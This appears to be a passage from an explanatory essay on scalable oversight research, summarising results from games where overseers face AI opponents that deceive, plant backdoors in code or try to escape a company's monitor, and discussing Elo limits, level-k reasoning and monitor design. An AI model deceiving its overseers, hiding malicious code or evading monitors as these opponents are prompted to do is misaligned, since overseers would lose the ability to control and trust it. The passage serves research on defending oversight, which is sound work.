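In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play four games that pit an overseer against an opponent trying to defeat it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one killer. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers and has to pick the right one. In Backdoor Code, the overseer checks a program for hidden malicious behaviour. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates the story and decides who won.

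The researchers gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They measured general ability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers, and plotted both Elo ratings against it. The table shows the overseer's estimated chance of success against an opponent 400 points higher in general ability, and which side's rating rose faster as general ability increased.

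| Game | Overseer's success | Side that improved faster |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseer |

For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 9 per cent.

At this gap, the Debate figure is much higher than the others but barely above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing.

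The percentages are also estimates for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, rather than for single contests between a weak overseer and a strong opponent. Every check has to succeed, so two checks that each work 70 per cent of the time both succeed 49 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the success rate for each number of steps from one to 20 and reported the highest, so on the same estimates a single check would do no better than the figures in the table.

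These numbers are discouraging, but the trends are less so. In Mafia, detection improved faster with general ability than deception did, whereas Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded the opposite from *Among Us*. In Debate and Wargames, the opponents hardly improved, although the Debate result varied with the set of questions. An overseer that keeps up in general ability could therefore do better over time in three of the four games. The ratings come from simple games in which the opponents were prompted to misbehave, so they are a rough guide at best.

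### Why a skill gap is not a gap in levels

We can't convert 400 rating points into a number of levels. Engels and colleagues didn't measure how deeply any of their models reasoned, and a stronger model can win for many other reasons.

In Backdoor Code, for example, stronger opponents won more often because more of their programs worked as intended. Among the programs that worked, those written by stronger models were no more likely to fool the overseer. The advantage came from programming ability, and nothing suggests that it involved thinking further ahead about what the overseer believed.

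Players can also differ in reasoning level without differing in skill. Zhang and colleagues' K = 2 and K = 3 players were both GPT-4, with the same knowledge and general ability, but the K = 3 prompt added one more layer of prediction.

Elo ratings can't represent levels properly, because the formula assumes that a larger advantage always makes winning more likely. In the coin game, a sender one level above the receiver always wins, but a sender two levels above always loses. If every sender at levels 0 to 3 played every receiver at those levels, each would win half its games. Elo would give them all the same rating and predict a 50 per cent chance in every match, although level-k theory predicts every result with certainty.

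The two gaps also call for different remedies. An overseer that is one level too shallow can set a minimum standard, inspect at random or look at the outcome. An overseer with too little skill may inspect the right case and still not understand what it sees. For instance, random code audits are of little use to someone who can't tell a harmful program from a safe one.

### From simulated players to AI systems

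Alon and colleagues' simulations did not use language models. The receiver knew exactly how each opponent on its list would behave, so it could recognise behaviour that didn't fit. Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar monitor could compare a language model's output with the output expected in that context, but they haven't tested one. Such a monitor would be hard to build for a general-purpose assistant, because its honest answers vary widely from one request to the next.

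An overseer of a real system also rarely has anything like a running total of its earnings. It may not find out that a piece of advice was bad until much later, if ever. An overseer could adapt the earnings check fairly directly where results are easy to measure, as in trading or routine software testing.

Unlike the simulated receiver, however, an overseer has some choice over the game. Engels and colleagues recommend oversight tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which greater ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. For example, a developer could require a system to submit work in a form that is easy to verify, and reject anything else.

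Most of these defences depend on the overseer getting good evidence of what a system has done. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so this evidence may become more difficult to get.
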